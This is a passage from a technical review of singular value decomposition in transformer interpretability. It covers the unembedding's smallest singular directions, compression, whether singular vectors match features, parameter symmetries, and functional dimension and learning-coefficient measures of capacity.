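The bottom band's changes had a logit distance 0.09 to 0.29 times that of random changes of equal length. But in all ten models, they changed the prediction and raised the loss several times as much on average. In the two Qwen models, for example, the prediction change was 3.5 and 4.1 times as large. Replacing the bottom band changed the most probable token in 25% to 48% of documents, compared with 10% to 29% for the random changes.

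The effects behind these averages vary widely between documents. For a typical prediction, the bottom band matters little more than a random subspace, but for a minority it matters much more. Per unit of logit distance, the bottom band had a larger effect than the random changes in 83% to 93% of documents, but its total effect was larger in only 47% to 68% because it moved the logits much less. The difference in loss was even more uneven. It was close to zero for the median document, and the tenth of documents with the largest excess accounted for at least 63% of the total.

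The prediction change per unit of logit distance stayed within about a factor of two of the random baseline across most of the spectrum. It rose steeply only in the last few bands and was highest in the bottom band in every model. Xu repeated the tests on code, at earlier positions in the text and in two instruction-tuned models. The equal-length result held in 55 of the 56 combinations of model, text and position, failing only for Qwen3-8B at the eighth token of code.

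The large singular values still matter more in total. Replacing the top band raised the loss by 0.96 to 1.75 nats in nine of the models, against 0.17 to 1.23 for the bottom band. A rise of 0.69 nats halves the probability of the correct token. The bottom band had the larger effect only in Llama-3.1-8B, at 0.79 nats against 0.60. But the bottom band holds only about 2% of the spectral energy (the sum of squared singular values), so a rule that keeps 98% of that energy could discard the whole band.

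These results depend on removing the artifacts. When Xu used the raw unembedding, without folding or centring, the bottom band of Pythia-70M changed the prediction less than random changes did, with a ratio of 0.71. In the Qwen models, a few final gains are close to zero, which creates two or three directions with almost no effect on the logits. These directions made up about 40% of the squared length of the bottom band's change. Leaving them out raised the ratios from 3.5 and 4.1 to 7.7 and 8.5.

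### Is the effect learned?

Xu traces the effect to the two most probable tokens in each document. The difference between their unembedding vectors, $w_1 - w_2$, determines how a change in the hidden state shifts the choice between them. If this difference pointed in a random direction, 5% of its squared length would lie in the bottom band. The measured share was usually several times higher, but for two tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, it was below 5%.

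Much of this comes from token frequency. Pairs of common tokens, drawn in proportion to how often the model predicts them, had 7 to 11 times the share of random pairs. The two leading candidates in a document had only 1.3 to 1.6 times the share of these common pairs. So the bottom band mostly separates common tokens from one another and, to a smaller extent, separates the candidates that fit a particular context.

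Xu tested whether the band carries the choice itself by replacing the band's content in one document with that from another document, whose top token was the first document's second-ranked token. In nine of the ten models, this closed 15% to 54% of the gap between the model's preferences on the two documents, beyond what random replacements of the same length closed. In the tenth, Qwen3-8B, it closed 13%, with a confidence interval that included zero. When Xu used randomly chosen documents instead, he found no selective transfer between the two leading tokens.

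Xu did not repeat the experiment on untrained models, but one of the tests suggests what it would show. Dividing all logits by a large temperature makes the prediction nearly uniform, as it is before training. At a temperature of 8, the bottom band's effect on the prediction fell from several times that of the random changes to between 0.09 and 0.30 times their effect, which matches its small logit distance. An untrained model should therefore show no excess over the random changes, although its unembedding also has small singular values. This would be simple to measure directly.

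Why this pattern arises is less certain. In simplified models of next-token training, the weights that rule out implausible tokens keep growing, while those that set the odds among plausible tokens stay finite. The directions with the smallest singular values would then encode the distinctions between plausible tokens. Xu's data fit this prediction but do not show that the directions with the largest singular values rule out implausible tokens.

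### The cost of cutting the smallest values

Low-rank compression usually discards the directions with the smallest singular values because this minimises the error in the matrix. Xu compared this rule with three alternatives for the unembedding, removing 5%, 10% or 20% of the directions without retraining. In every case, Xu replaced the removed component with its average value.

Discarding the smallest singular values raised the loss more than discarding random directions in every model, even though it usually changed the logits less. When 20% were discarded, the difference in loss was 0.11 to 1.24 nats. Xu then ranked the same singular directions by their expected effect on the prediction, calculated once from the 512 calibration documents. Discarding the lowest 20% on this ranking raised the loss by 0.07 to 0.28 nats less than discarding random directions. The directions discarded under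 the two rankings overlapped by at most 27%.

The third alternative, which accounts for how much the hidden states vary in each direction but ignores the token probabilities, did even better in most models. So an engineer can avoid most of the damage without measuring predictions, as long as the ranking takes the activations into account. This agrees with the feed-forward results, where a small singular value can matter because the inputs vary strongly along its direction. In Xu's models too, the hidden states near the output varied 1.5 to 6.6 times more in the bottom band than they would if the variation were spread equally among directions.

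### Why other studies found little damage

Several studies removed small singular directions and saw little change. *HARP* (2025), a method for detecting false statements made by language models, splits the hidden state using the singular vectors of the unembedding. It assigns the top 95% of directions to meaning and the bottom 5% to what it calls a reasoning subspace. Xu notes that the HARP paper reports almost the same top-ranked tokens after removing the bottom directions. Xu also cites Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), who found that removing the smallest 5% to 15% of singular values left task accuracy largely unchanged.

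These measures change only if the model ranks the tokens or answers differently. If the probability of the correct token falls from 90% to 60%, that token is still the model's first choice and accuracy stays the same, but the loss on it rises by 0.41 nats. Multiple-choice accuracy depends on even fewer comparisons, those among the listed answers. Averaging over many documents also dilutes an effect that is large in only a minority of them.

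A removal that leaves most predictions intact may still do more damage than removing the same amount in random directions. Xu tested this by applying *HARP*'s removal to Llama-3.1-8B, using the raw unembedding as *HARP* does. The most probable token stayed first in 47% of documents, compared with 68% for random removals of the same length. The prediction change was 4.3 times as large as with random removals.

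In the two Qwen models, whether *HARP*'s removal did more damage than random removals depended on the measure. The original top token stayed first more often after *HARP*'s removal, in about 15% of documents compared with 5% to 13% after random removals. But when it did not stay first, it often fell much further after *HARP*'s removal. In Qwen3-8B, its median rank was 37,732 after *HARP*'s removal and 1,110 after random removals. Xu's prompts and scoring differ from *HARP*'s, so these results do not show that the original figures were wrong.

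These directions can carry information even if the top token changes little. *HARP* feeds its detector the hidden state's component in the bottom 5% of directions and reports better results than existing methods, which would be hard to explain if those directions held only noise.

Directions with small singular values can also affect predictions through the final normalisation, a route that Xu's main test excludes. Xu cites Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), who studied "entropy neurons", hidden units that write mainly into the smallest directions of the unembedding. These units make the hidden state longer, so the normalisation shrinks everything else and the prediction becomes less confident. In Pythia, roughly 40% of what these units do to the prediction comes through this route, while the share is twice as high, near 80%, in both GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 7B. When Xu let the normalisation respond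 to the changes as it does in a real model, the bottom band's effects still exceeded those of random changes.

For matrices inside the network, the conflicting results also come from different procedures. Staats and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing small singular values from specific matrices in specific layers improved accuracy without further fine-tuning. In their own experiments, they removed singular values from every matrix of a given type at once and measured perplexity. In contrast to the earlier improvements, Hsu, Hua and colleagues (2022) found that after fine-tuning a 12-layer BERT to judge sentence similarity, removing the smallest tenth of each layer's singular values hurt performance as much as removing the second-largest tenth.

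Pruning can improve a model on some tasks and harm it on others, because a direction can carry learned information that helps with some inputs and hurts with others. If pruning improves performance on one task, the removed directions were unhelpful for that task, but training may still have shaped them.

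## Do singular vectors correspond to features the model uses?

A direction in the weights can carry learned information without matching any concept the model represents. Many researchers still use singular vectors as candidate features because these vectors are quick to compute and need no extra training. Some of them have readable meanings and affect the model's predictions. But every matrix has singular vectors, whether or not it contains features, and the vectors depend partly on the analyst's choices.

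### Reading singular vectors as lists of words

In 2022, Beren Millidge and Sid Black of the AI company Conjecture published a simple method and applied it to GPT-2 models. They decomposed each head's value–output product and each feed-forward matrix, and took the singular vectors $v$ that lie in the residual stream. They then multiplied each $v$ by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ to give every token a score, and listed the tokens with the highest scores.

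Many lists had a clear theme. In head 10 of layer 22 of GPT-2 Medium, the second singular vector gave words about writing, the third and fourth gave words about recording, and the seventh gave words about social media. The first singular vector of a head often gave only the most common tokens. Brown reports a similar pattern in the image classifier VGG-16, where the top direction tended to respond to fur or hair, a texture that many classes share. Query–key products gave much less readable lists.

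Millidge and Black labelled 960 singular vectors of GPT-2 Medium's $W_{in}$ matrices by hand, 40 in each layer. They accepted a vector if about 70–80% of its top tokens fitted one theme. The share they accepted was higher in deeper layers and lower for smaller singular values. They then used GPT-3 to label the first 30 vectors of the feed-forward matrices in three sizes of GPT-2. GPT-3 found a theme for about 70–80% of them, and this share did not fall across the 30. Millidge and Black describe the GPT-3 labels as noisy and biased towards finding themes.

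As a control, the same method produced no themes on random Gaussian matrices, so the unembedding does not turn every direction into a readable list. But this does not show that the singular vectors are special. A head of width 64 writes to a 64-dimensional subspace, and if that whole subspace concerns writing and media, random directions inside it may give readable lists too. A better control would randomly rotate the singular vectors within the subspace and label the new vectors the same way.

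Readable lists can also come from simple word statistics. The singular vectors of a table that counts how often each word appears in each document group related words too, though the table performs no computation. Evidence of what a direction does is therefore more useful than a readable list. When Millidge and Black deleted the "fire" direction from one head, the probability of "fire" fell much more than when they deleted other directions. However, deleting a direction from a single matrix rarely changed the model's overall behaviour.

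### Singular directions inside attention heads

*Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) tests how many singular directions GPT-2 Small needs for three tasks. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model completes a sentence such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to" with "Anna". In the greater-than task, it completes a range of years with a later year, and in the gender pronoun task, it chooses "he" or "she" for a named person.

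Ahmad and colleagues gave each singular direction a mask value $m_k$ between 0 and 1. In the value–output and feed-forward matrices, a direction with a low mask value receives activations from a slightly different prompt with a different answer. In the query–key products, a low value simply weakens the direction. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained only the masks, to minimise

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_m) + \lambda \sum_k m_k$$

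where $p$ is the full model's prediction and $p_m$ the masked model's. The second term favours masks that keep few directions.

| Task | Directions kept | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked and full | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 8.7% | 0.21 | 0.70 and 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Greater-than | 4.8% | 0.23 | Not applicable | 0.33 |
| Gender pronoun | 3.2% | 0.13 | 0.75 and 0.77 | 0.86 |

The percentages in the table count only non-zero singular directions. Ahmad and colleagues also report sparsity relative to the full size of the matrices. For IOI, that figure is 98.7% instead of 91.3%, but it includes directions whose singular values must be zero because the heads are narrow.

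The trained masks reproduced the model's predictions better than keeping the directions with the largest singular values or keeping randomly chosen directions. A direction's singular value is therefore a poor guide to whether a task needs that direction. A mask trained on a random rotation of each head's directions might work equally well, so the results do not show that singular vectors are the best basis.

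Head 9.6 is important for IOI, and several of its query–key directions seem to have separate roles. In one direction, scores averaged 3.52 for names and −4.44 for action words. Another direction also gave names high scores, often higher at the first mention. The top direction responded 20 to 25 times more strongly to the first token than to later ones. Similar directions appeared in other heads regardless of the task.

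However, these directions depend on an arbitrary part of the weights. Ahmad and colleagues add the query and key biases to the query–key product as an extra row and column. The key bias has no effect on GPT-2's behaviour, but it changes the singular vectors of the extended matrix. Setting the key bias to zero before the decomposition would remove this dependence.

Ahmad and colleagues also ran a causal test on the pronoun task. They replaced the activations of selected value–output directions with the average for the opposite gender, and multiplied the singular values by factors that reached at least 20. At the higher factors, nearly all predictions switched pronoun. This shows that the directions can control the choice, but because the amplification was so strong, it is weaker evidence that the model relies on them at their normal strength.

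### Why attention might align with features

In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) built a small model whose features they could observe directly. It had to store 20 features in 10 dimensions, reconstruct them, and attend to a token pair when the query contained one particular feature and the key contained another. After training, the top singular vectors of the query–key product pointed along these two features. In a larger version, with 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 feature pairs that mattered for attention, all 20 pairs aligned with singular vectors.

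Franco and colleagues attribute this to two effects of training. It turns the singular vectors towards the features that matter for attention. It also makes those features perpendicular to the others, because overlapping features cause reconstruction errors. They prove that the alignment is exact if the features spread evenly in all directions and only one pair of features matters, and approximate if the overlaps between features are small enough.

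In the larger experiment, the target scores of the 20 pairs fell in equal steps from 26 to 7, which made alignment easier to see by keeping the singular values apart. If two pairs had equal singular values, the decomposition could return any mixture of them.

In a real model the features are unknown, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of alignment instead. An attention score is a sum with one term per singular direction:

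$$x_i W_Q W_K^T x_j^T = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_i u_k)(v_k^T x_j^T)$$

If attention depends on a few features that align with singular vectors, a few terms should dominate. *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) had already used this sparsity to trace parts of the IOI circuit in GPT-2. Franco and colleagues compared the attended token's score with the average score of the others, and tracked the terms through the training of Pythia-160M. In the heads involved in IOI, fewer terms came to dominate on average, though not in every head. The largest terms often came from some of the smallest singular values.

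They also report that 1 to 4 terms were typically enough to reach the full score difference. This count can mislead because terms can cancel. For example, the terms 5, 4, −4 and −3 add up to 2. The first term alone exceeds that, so the count is 1, even though all four terms are large. Their other measure divides the square of the terms' average size by the average of their squares. It is 1 when all terms are the same size and 0.97 here, so it correctly shows that the terms are not concentrated.

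When Franco and colleagues randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values, the concentration disappeared, so the spectrum alone does not explain it. But the rotated vectors form a different matrix, which computes different scores. A stricter control would keep the matrix and change only the basis. For a head without rotary encoding, $W_QA$ and $W_KA^{-T}$ give the same score for any invertible $A$, but changing $A$ generally changes the terms that their columns contribute to it. An analyst could check whether the singular vectors give fewer large terms than a random $A$.

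### Singular directions in feed-forward matrices

*SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, an ICML 2026 paper by Xue and Andrzejak, decomposes the feed-forward matrices of GPT-2 models. Each singular direction gives a detector, which matches an input pattern, and an effector, which determines the output. The method estimates each pair's direct contribution to a prediction. Xue and Andrzejak report that it is orders of magnitude faster than methods that train a separate network to find features. This speed is not evidence that the pairs correspond to features the model uses.

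The nonlinearity makes $W_{in}$ harder to split than $W_{out}$. The outputs of $W_{out}$'s directions add up in the residual stream, but the contributions of $W_{in}$'s directions add up before the activation function. If two of them contribute 1 and −1 to a ReLU unit, the unit returns 0, but applying ReLU to each contribution separately gives 1 and 0, which add up to 1. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* avoids this problem by decomposing the linear map that reproduces a model's computation on one input, but the result describes only that input.

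In the preprint *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, Manvi and Tajreen (2026) argue against decomposing whole matrices. Working with Gemma-2-2B, they split each matrix into blocks of input coordinates, decomposed the blocks separately, and measured what share of the layer's actual output lay along each direction. For the attention output of layer 18, the average share was 0.383 for the block directions and 0.102 for the singular vectors of the whole matrix.

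This comparison puts perpendicular vectors at a disadvantage. With the default settings, each method has eight directions for this matrix. The shares of eight perpendicular directions can average at most 0.125, because they cannot add up to more than 1. The singular vectors of the whole matrix come close to that limit. The shares of the block directions would add up to about 3, which is possible only if many of the directions nearly coincide.

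The blocks are also arbitrary, because reordering the hidden units puts different units in each block. A change of basis inside the heads alters the blocks of the attention-output matrix. The directions that Manvi and Tajreen extract can therefore differ between two models that compute the same function.

### Singular vectors are always perpendicular

Singular vectors are perpendicular even in a random matrix, so an analyst cannot cite this as evidence that a model keeps its features separate. If the features overlap, the decomposition can miss all of them. Suppose that a matrix measures two features, $f_1 = (1, 0)$ and $f_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, and writes each result to its own output coordinate:

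$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.6 \\ 0 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its input singular vectors, with singular values of about 1.26 and 0.63, point along $f_1 + f_2$ and $f_1 - f_2$, neither of which is a feature. A matrix also has no more singular directions than its rank, so if there are more features than dimensions, some features cannot have their own singular direction.

Whether two directions are perpendicular also depends on the coordinates. Suppose a normalisation layer has gains of 3 and 1, so it scales $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(3x_1, x_2)$. The directions $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ are perpendicular after the gain. Their dot products with the scaled vector are $3x_1 + x_2$ and $3x_1 - x_2$, which correspond to the directions $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$ before the gain. Those are only 37 degrees apart. A reading matrix therefore generally has different singular vectors depending on whether the gain is folded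 into it. *From Weights to Concepts*, a 2026 study of the image–text model CLIP, folds the LayerNorm into the attention weights.

Folding removes the arbitrary split between gain and matrix, but decomposing the folded matrix still weights all directions of the normalised vector equally. An analyst could instead decompose $C^{1/2}M$, where $C$ is the covariance of real inputs. This gives more weight to directions in which the inputs vary more, and usually produces different singular vectors. Both choices are reasonable, so a study should state which one it uses.

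### Near-equal singular values

When two singular values are nearly equal, a tiny change in the weights can turn their vectors a long way. The matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1.001 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{has its singular vectors on the axes, but}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.001 \\ 0.001 & 1.001 \end{pmatrix}$$

has singular vectors about 32 degrees away from them. For a symmetric matrix of this form, with an off-diagonal entry $\varepsilon$ and a difference $g$ between the diagonal entries, the angle is

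$$\tfrac12 \arctan\frac{2\varepsilon}{g}$$

Changing the sign of the two small entries turns the vectors 32 degrees the other way. If the diagonal entries were 1 and 2, the same small entries would turn the vectors by only 0.06 degrees.

A reader raised this objection to Millidge and Black's work because many of a head's singular values looked almost equal in their plot. Millidge and Black replied that the zeros forced by the head's width had distorted the scale, and that the 64 non-zero values fell roughly exponentially. This reduces the problem but does not remove it. If 64 values fall exponentially by a factor of ten overall, neighbouring values differ by only about 4%, so a change of a few percent can still mix neighbouring vectors.

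When two singular vectors have close singular values, the plane they span is much more stable than either vector alone, as long as the other singular values are further away. An analyst who finds "lawsuits" in one vector and "prisons" in the other should therefore treat the pair as one two-dimensional subspace.

### Which parts of a transformer have a meaningful basis

A basis is meaningful if the model's function distinguishes its directions from other directions. Parameter symmetries show where this is the case.

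| Part of the model | Changes that preserve behaviour | What the function singles out |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward hidden units | Reordering, and rescaling in some designs | Individual units |
| Value–output interior of a head | Any invertible matrix | No direction |
| Query–key interior, full rotary encoding | A stretch and a turn for each pair | The plane of each rotary pair |
| Residual stream, RMSNorm with folded gains | Any rotation | No direction |
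| Residual stream, LayerNorm with folded gains | Rotations that keep the all-ones direction | The all-ones direction |
| Vocabulary | None | Individual tokens |

The vocabulary has a fixed basis with readable labels, which is why Millidge and Black translated their vectors into tokens. Hidden units also have a fixed basis, because the activation function acts on each unit separately. The space inside an attention head has no fixed basis, so "coordinate 12 of this head's values" does not identify anything in the function the model computes.

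Training can still favour certain coordinates even when the model's function doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. For example, Adam scales each coordinate's update separately, so an individual coordinate of the residual stream may end up with unusually large values. Such a pattern is evidence about the training process, but a model without it can compute the same function.

Even in a meaningful basis, some units or weights may not have a simple meaning. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* used a language model to write short accounts of when individual weights matter, then checked these accounts on new text. It found 5–9% of weights interpretable in two ordinary models, and 17–35% of non-zero weights interpretable in two models whose weights are mostly zero.

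### Bilinear layers

Bilinear layers make it possible to decompose a feed-forward layer without ignoring a nonlinearity. They are gated layers without the function $g$, so they compute $(xW_{gate} \odot xW_{up})W_{down}$. Every output is then a sum of products of two inputs. For a chosen output direction, a symmetric matrix $Q$ contains all the coefficients, and its eigenvectors $v_i$ and eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ give the output exactly:

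$$xQx^T = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(x v_i)^2$$

Reordering or rescaling the hidden units does not change $Q$. In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025) used this method on small image classifiers. The top eigenvectors for handwritten digits resembled strokes of those digits. Across five training runs, these eigenvectors had average cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9, depending on model size. Keeping only a few eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%.

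Pearce and colleagues also tested the decomposition on a case with a known answer. They trained a classifier to recognise images similar to one particular image of a "1" or to its negative. The decomposition gave one large positive eigenvalue, and its eigenvector showed the target image. This is strong evidence that the method can recover a learned rule, at least in a simple network.

But exact eigenvectors are not always features either. A layer that computes $x_1x_2$ responds when two features occur together, but the eigenvectors of its matrix $Q$ point along their sum, $(1, 1)$, and difference, $(1, -1)$, with eigenvalues ½ and −½. The method also requires a bilinear model, so it cannot exactly decompose existing models with GELU or SwiGLU layers. Pearce and colleagues found that bilinear language models matched the usual design for the same training time and were slightly worse for the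 same amount of data.

### Exposing a procedure with random permutations

Lutz, Haris and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics*, removed arbitrary coordinates during training instead of afterwards. They studied small transformers that classify a new point from labelled examples in the prompt. The correct answer does not depend on the order of the feature coordinates or on the names of the classes. At every layer, they therefore permuted the feature and label coordinates randomly, ran attention, and undid the permutation:

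$$Z_{\ell+1} = Z_\ell + \mathrm{Attn}(Z_\ell P_\ell)\,P_\ell^T$$

A fixed permutation would achieve nothing, because the weights could absorb it. With a new permutation on every pass, the layer has to work in any order of the coordinates. The trained weights had a simple pattern, from which Lutz and colleagues read an update rule. With the examples' features in the rows of $X$ and their labels in the rows of $Y$, each layer computes

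$$A = \mathrm{softmax}(\alpha XX^T + \gamma YY^T), \qquad X \to X + \alpha' AX, \qquad Y \to Y + \gamma' AY$$

Examples with similar features or the same label attract each other, which separates the classes from layer to layer.

The constrained and ordinary models agreed in their predictions and in their sensitivity to input changes about as well as two ordinary training runs do. Averaged over five runs of each type, their probabilities for the correct class agreed with $R^2$ above 0.98. This supports the rule as a description of the ordinary models, but does not prove that their layers follow the same steps. The models also had one head per layer and no feed-forward or normalisation layers.

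Singular vectors alone would not have revealed this rule. In the part of the query–key product that acts on the features, the rule corresponds to a multiple of the identity matrix. All its singular values are equal, so any orthonormal basis is a valid set of singular vectors. The matrix as a whole compares the features of two examples, but no individual direction has a distinct role.

### Controls for a feature claim

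A claim that a singular vector represents a feature needs a comparison with random vectors labelled in the same way. An analyst can draw random matrices with the same shape and singular values as the trained one, mix their singular vectors with the trained ones, and give them all to a labeller who does not know which is which. If the labeller finds themes in 75% of the trained vectors and 60% of the random ones, the 75% is much weaker evidence than it would seem without the comparison. The analyst can also rotate the trained vectors within the head's subspace to test whether the singular basis is better than another basis for the same information.

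The vector should also be stable. An analyst can test this by adding a little noise to the weights, or using a slightly earlier checkpoint, and repeating the decomposition. If individual vectors change but the subspace spanned by a group of them stays the same, the claim should be about the subspace.

A feature that appears in several training runs is less likely to be an accident of one run. But separately trained models can have differently rotated residual streams, so a direct comparison of their vectors may show no agreement even if the models compute the same function. For two RMSNorm models with the same $d$, the analyst can first fold in the gains and run both models on the same text. If the rows of $X_1$ and $X_2$ hold their residual-stream vectors at the same layer, the singular value decomposition

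$$X_1^T X_2 = U\Sigma V^T$$

gives the rotation $R = UV^T$ that brings $X_1R$ as close as possible to $X_2$. The analyst should fit $R$ on one text and check it on another, because a rotation with millions of free parameters can fit a small sample by chance. The heads also need matching, and random directions should go through the same procedure. Pearce and colleagues could compare their digit eigenvectors without this step because pixels and digit classes have the same order in every run.

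Finally, showing that the model uses the direction requires a causal test. The analyst changes the activation along that direction, keeping it within its normal range, and compares the effect with that of equally large changes along random directions in the same head. The predicted behaviour should change more than unrelated behaviour. If nothing changes, the model may still use the direction, because other layers can compensate for the change.

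A harder test is to remove the other directions. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has developed a method that learns components of the weights instead of using singular vectors. It trains them so that the model's behaviour survives when many other components are removed, including sets chosen to do as much damage as possible. Analysts could test singular vectors in the same way, by removing whichever combination of the other directions does the most damage and checking whether the few directions thought to explain a behaviour still produce it.

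## Do raw spectra measure a model's capacity?

Researchers use the word "capacity" for at least four quantities. Analysts often reduce a spectrum to one number, such as the effective rank, and treat that number as the model's capacity. The table compares the four quantities for the query–key pair of one head in the smallest GPT-2.

| Quantity | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | How many numbers the model stores | 98,304 |
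| Functional dimension | In how many independent ways the function can change | 94,208 |
| Learning coefficient | How complex the trained solution is | At most 47,104 |
| Compressibility | How much of the matrices an engineer can discard | Depends on method and task |

The architecture fixes the first two, while the other two also depend on training. The spectrum of a stored matrix measures none of them directly.

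### Effective rank can change when the function does not

Effective rank, the exponential of the entropy of the normalised singular values, depends on the basis inside a head. In a head without rotary encoding, changing $W_Q$ from $\mathrm{diag}(2, 1)$ to $\mathrm{diag}(2, 0.01)$ and $W_K$ from $\mathrm{diag}(2, 1)$ to $\mathrm{diag}(2, 100)$ leaves the attention scores the same. But the effective rank of $W_Q$ falls from 1.89 to 1.03, and that of $W_K$ falls from 1.89 to 1.10. Averaging over the two matrices does not remove this dependence, because both values fall.

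The query–key product is $\mathrm{diag}(4, 1)$ in both cases, with an effective rank of 1.65. The effective rank is invariant, but it still does not measure capacity. Multiplying the product by 10 makes attention far more concentrated but leaves the effective rank at 1.65. An untrained head also has an effective rank close to the maximum.

### Functional dimension

The Jacobian contains the derivatives of a model's outputs on many inputs with respect to every parameter. Its rank is the number of independent ways a small change in the weights can change the function. An architecture's functional dimension is this rank at generic weights, and it measures the size of the set of functions the architecture can express. In the model $y = a \cdot b \cdot x$, the two derivatives are $bx$ and $ax$, which are proportional, so the two parameters give a functional dimension of 1. The rank drops to 0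 only at the exceptional point $(0, 0)$.

*Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* (2025) states the general rule for models whose outputs are polynomials in the weights. If a model has $m$ parameters and the generic rank is $r$, the set of functions it can compute has dimension $r$, and the weights that compute a typical function in that set form a set of dimension $m - r$.

For one head's query–key pair, the parameter count is $2 \cdot 768 \cdot 64 = 98{,}304$. The change of basis inside the head removes $64^2$ dimensions:

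$$2 \cdot 768 \cdot 64 - 64^2 = 94{,}208$$

Henry and colleagues give the same count in general form, $2ad - a^2$ for a head of width $a$. Counting the product's parameters directly confirms it. Choosing a 64-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional space takes $64 \cdot 704 = 45{,}056$ numbers. A rank-64 product needs one such subspace for the queries, another for the keys, and a 64 by 64 matrix between them, for a total of 94,208 numbers.

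A full attention layer has $h$ heads with key width $d_k$ and value width $d_v$. The changes of basis that Zhao and colleagues list make $d_k^2 + d_v^2$ dimensions of each head redundant. *Generic Fibers and Functional Dimension of Multi-Head Attention* proves that generic weights have no other redundancy and derives a formula for the functional dimension from this. For heads no wider than the residual stream, and without biases or rotary encoding, the count is

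$$h\,\big[\,2d(d_k + d_v) - d_k^2 - d_v^2\,\big]$$

In most designs the head widths add up to $d$. The layer then has $4d^2$ parameters for any number of heads $h$, but its functional dimension is $(4 - 2/h)\,d^2$. With $d = 768$, every layer in the following table has 2,359,296 parameters.

| Heads | Head width | Functional dimension | Share of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 768 | 1,179,648 | 50% |
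| 2 | 384 | 1,769,472 | 75% |
| 4 | 192 | 2,064,384 | 87.5% |
| 12 | 64 | 2,260,992 | 95.8% |
| 48 | 16 | 2,334,720 | 99.0% |

Parameter count is therefore a fair way to compare layers with many narrow heads, but not layers with a few wide heads. In an attention layer of Llama 3 8B, the redundant dimensions make up only 0.3% of the 42 million parameters.

*Generic Fibers and Functional Dimension of Multi-Head Attention* also tested this by varying the number of heads at a fixed parameter count. The number of bits the model could memorise per parameter changed with the number of heads. Dividing the bits memorised by functional dimension instead removed most, but not all, of this variation.

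Other definitions of capacity can rank these layers differently. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) measures capacity by total key dimension, the key width summed over the heads. By that measure, every layer in the table has the same capacity, 768.

### Memorisation has no fixed price per parameter

*How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) searched for the narrowest one-layer model that could memorise each of a series of datasets, ranging from 45 to 49,920 facts. The number of non-embedding parameters per fact fell steadily as the datasets grew. A logarithmic curve best described how the required width grew with the number of facts. If the weights have fixed precision, this trend must eventually end, unless the embeddings hold the rest of the information.

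The result also depended on the training procedure. After a broad hyperparameter search, structured datasets needed narrower models than unstructured ones. When the search covered only the learning rate and batch size, as in earlier work, the difference among three families of data disappeared. Measured capacity therefore partly reflects how well the training worked.

In theory, each parameter can store even more. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* cites a result by Kajitsuka and Sato (2025) that, up to logarithmic factors, about $\sqrt{N}$ parameters are enough to memorise the next token for $N$ sufficiently distinct sequences. But $N$ independent yes/no answers contain $N$ bits, so each parameter would have to hold about $\sqrt{N}$ bits, which 16- or 32-bit weights cannot do for large $N$.

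### Directions that exist but barely show

Functional dimension counts a direction in full even if its effect is too small to measure. *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* (Konda, 2026), a single-author preprint from October, gives an extreme example. It studies a stack of single-head attention layers without skip connections, feed-forward parts or masks. It proves that for softmax attention with generic weights, the function the stack computes determines the combined value map and every layer's scores, expressed in the coordinates of the input. This settles the conjecture by Henry and colleagues for softmax and the other real-analytic normalisations.

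The proof also explains why deep layers are hard to detect. Suppose two tokens are $m + \varepsilon z$ and $m - \varepsilon z$. One softmax layer shifts their average by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon^2$ and shrinks their difference to the order of $\varepsilon^3$. The next layer receives this smaller difference, so its effect on the average is only of order $\varepsilon^6$.

Konda then considers what happens when the query and key matrices of all layers shrink together in proportion to a small number $t$. The Jacobian's singular values for layer $i$ shrink as

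$$t^{\,2 \cdot 3^{i-1} - 1}$$

which gives $t$, $t^5$, $t^{17}$ and $t^{53}$ for the first four layers. At $t = 0.1$, the fourth layer's values are of the order of $10^{-53}$, apart from constant factors, while 64-bit arithmetic has a relative precision of about $10^{-16}$. An analyst who counted non-zero singular values numerically would miss directions that the theorem proves to exist. In a real transformer, skip connections carry the differences between tokens past each layer, so these exponents need not apply there.

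### The learning coefficient

Functional dimension describes an architecture, and every trained model with that architecture has the same value. A measure of the trained solution has to depend on where training ended. Classical statistics uses half the parameter count for this purpose, but that rule assumes that every direction in weight space affects the predictions. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory replaces it with the learning coefficient $\lambda$. As Shirodkar summarises the theory, the Bayesian free energy, a score that combines fit and complexity, grows with the number of examples $n$ as

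$$F_n = nL_0 + \lambda \log n - (m-1)\log\log n + O(1)$$

where $L_0$ is the loss at the best weights and the multiplicity $m$ is a second, less important constant. If $\lambda$ is lower, the model pays a smaller penalty for complexity.

Let $K$ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the best predictions and those of nearby weights. The volume of the region where $K$ is below a tolerance $\varepsilon$ shrinks as $\varepsilon^\lambda$ when $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, apart from logarithmic factors. A single direction's contribution to $\lambda$ follows from how $K$ grows with the distance $t$ along it.

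| Direction | Growth of $K$ | Width of the region | Contribution to $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $t^2$ | $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ | 1/2 |
| Isolated learned degeneracy of order $k$ | $t^{2k}$ | $\varepsilon^{1/(2k)}$ | $1/(2k)$ |
| Symmetry | Always 0 | Constant | 0 |

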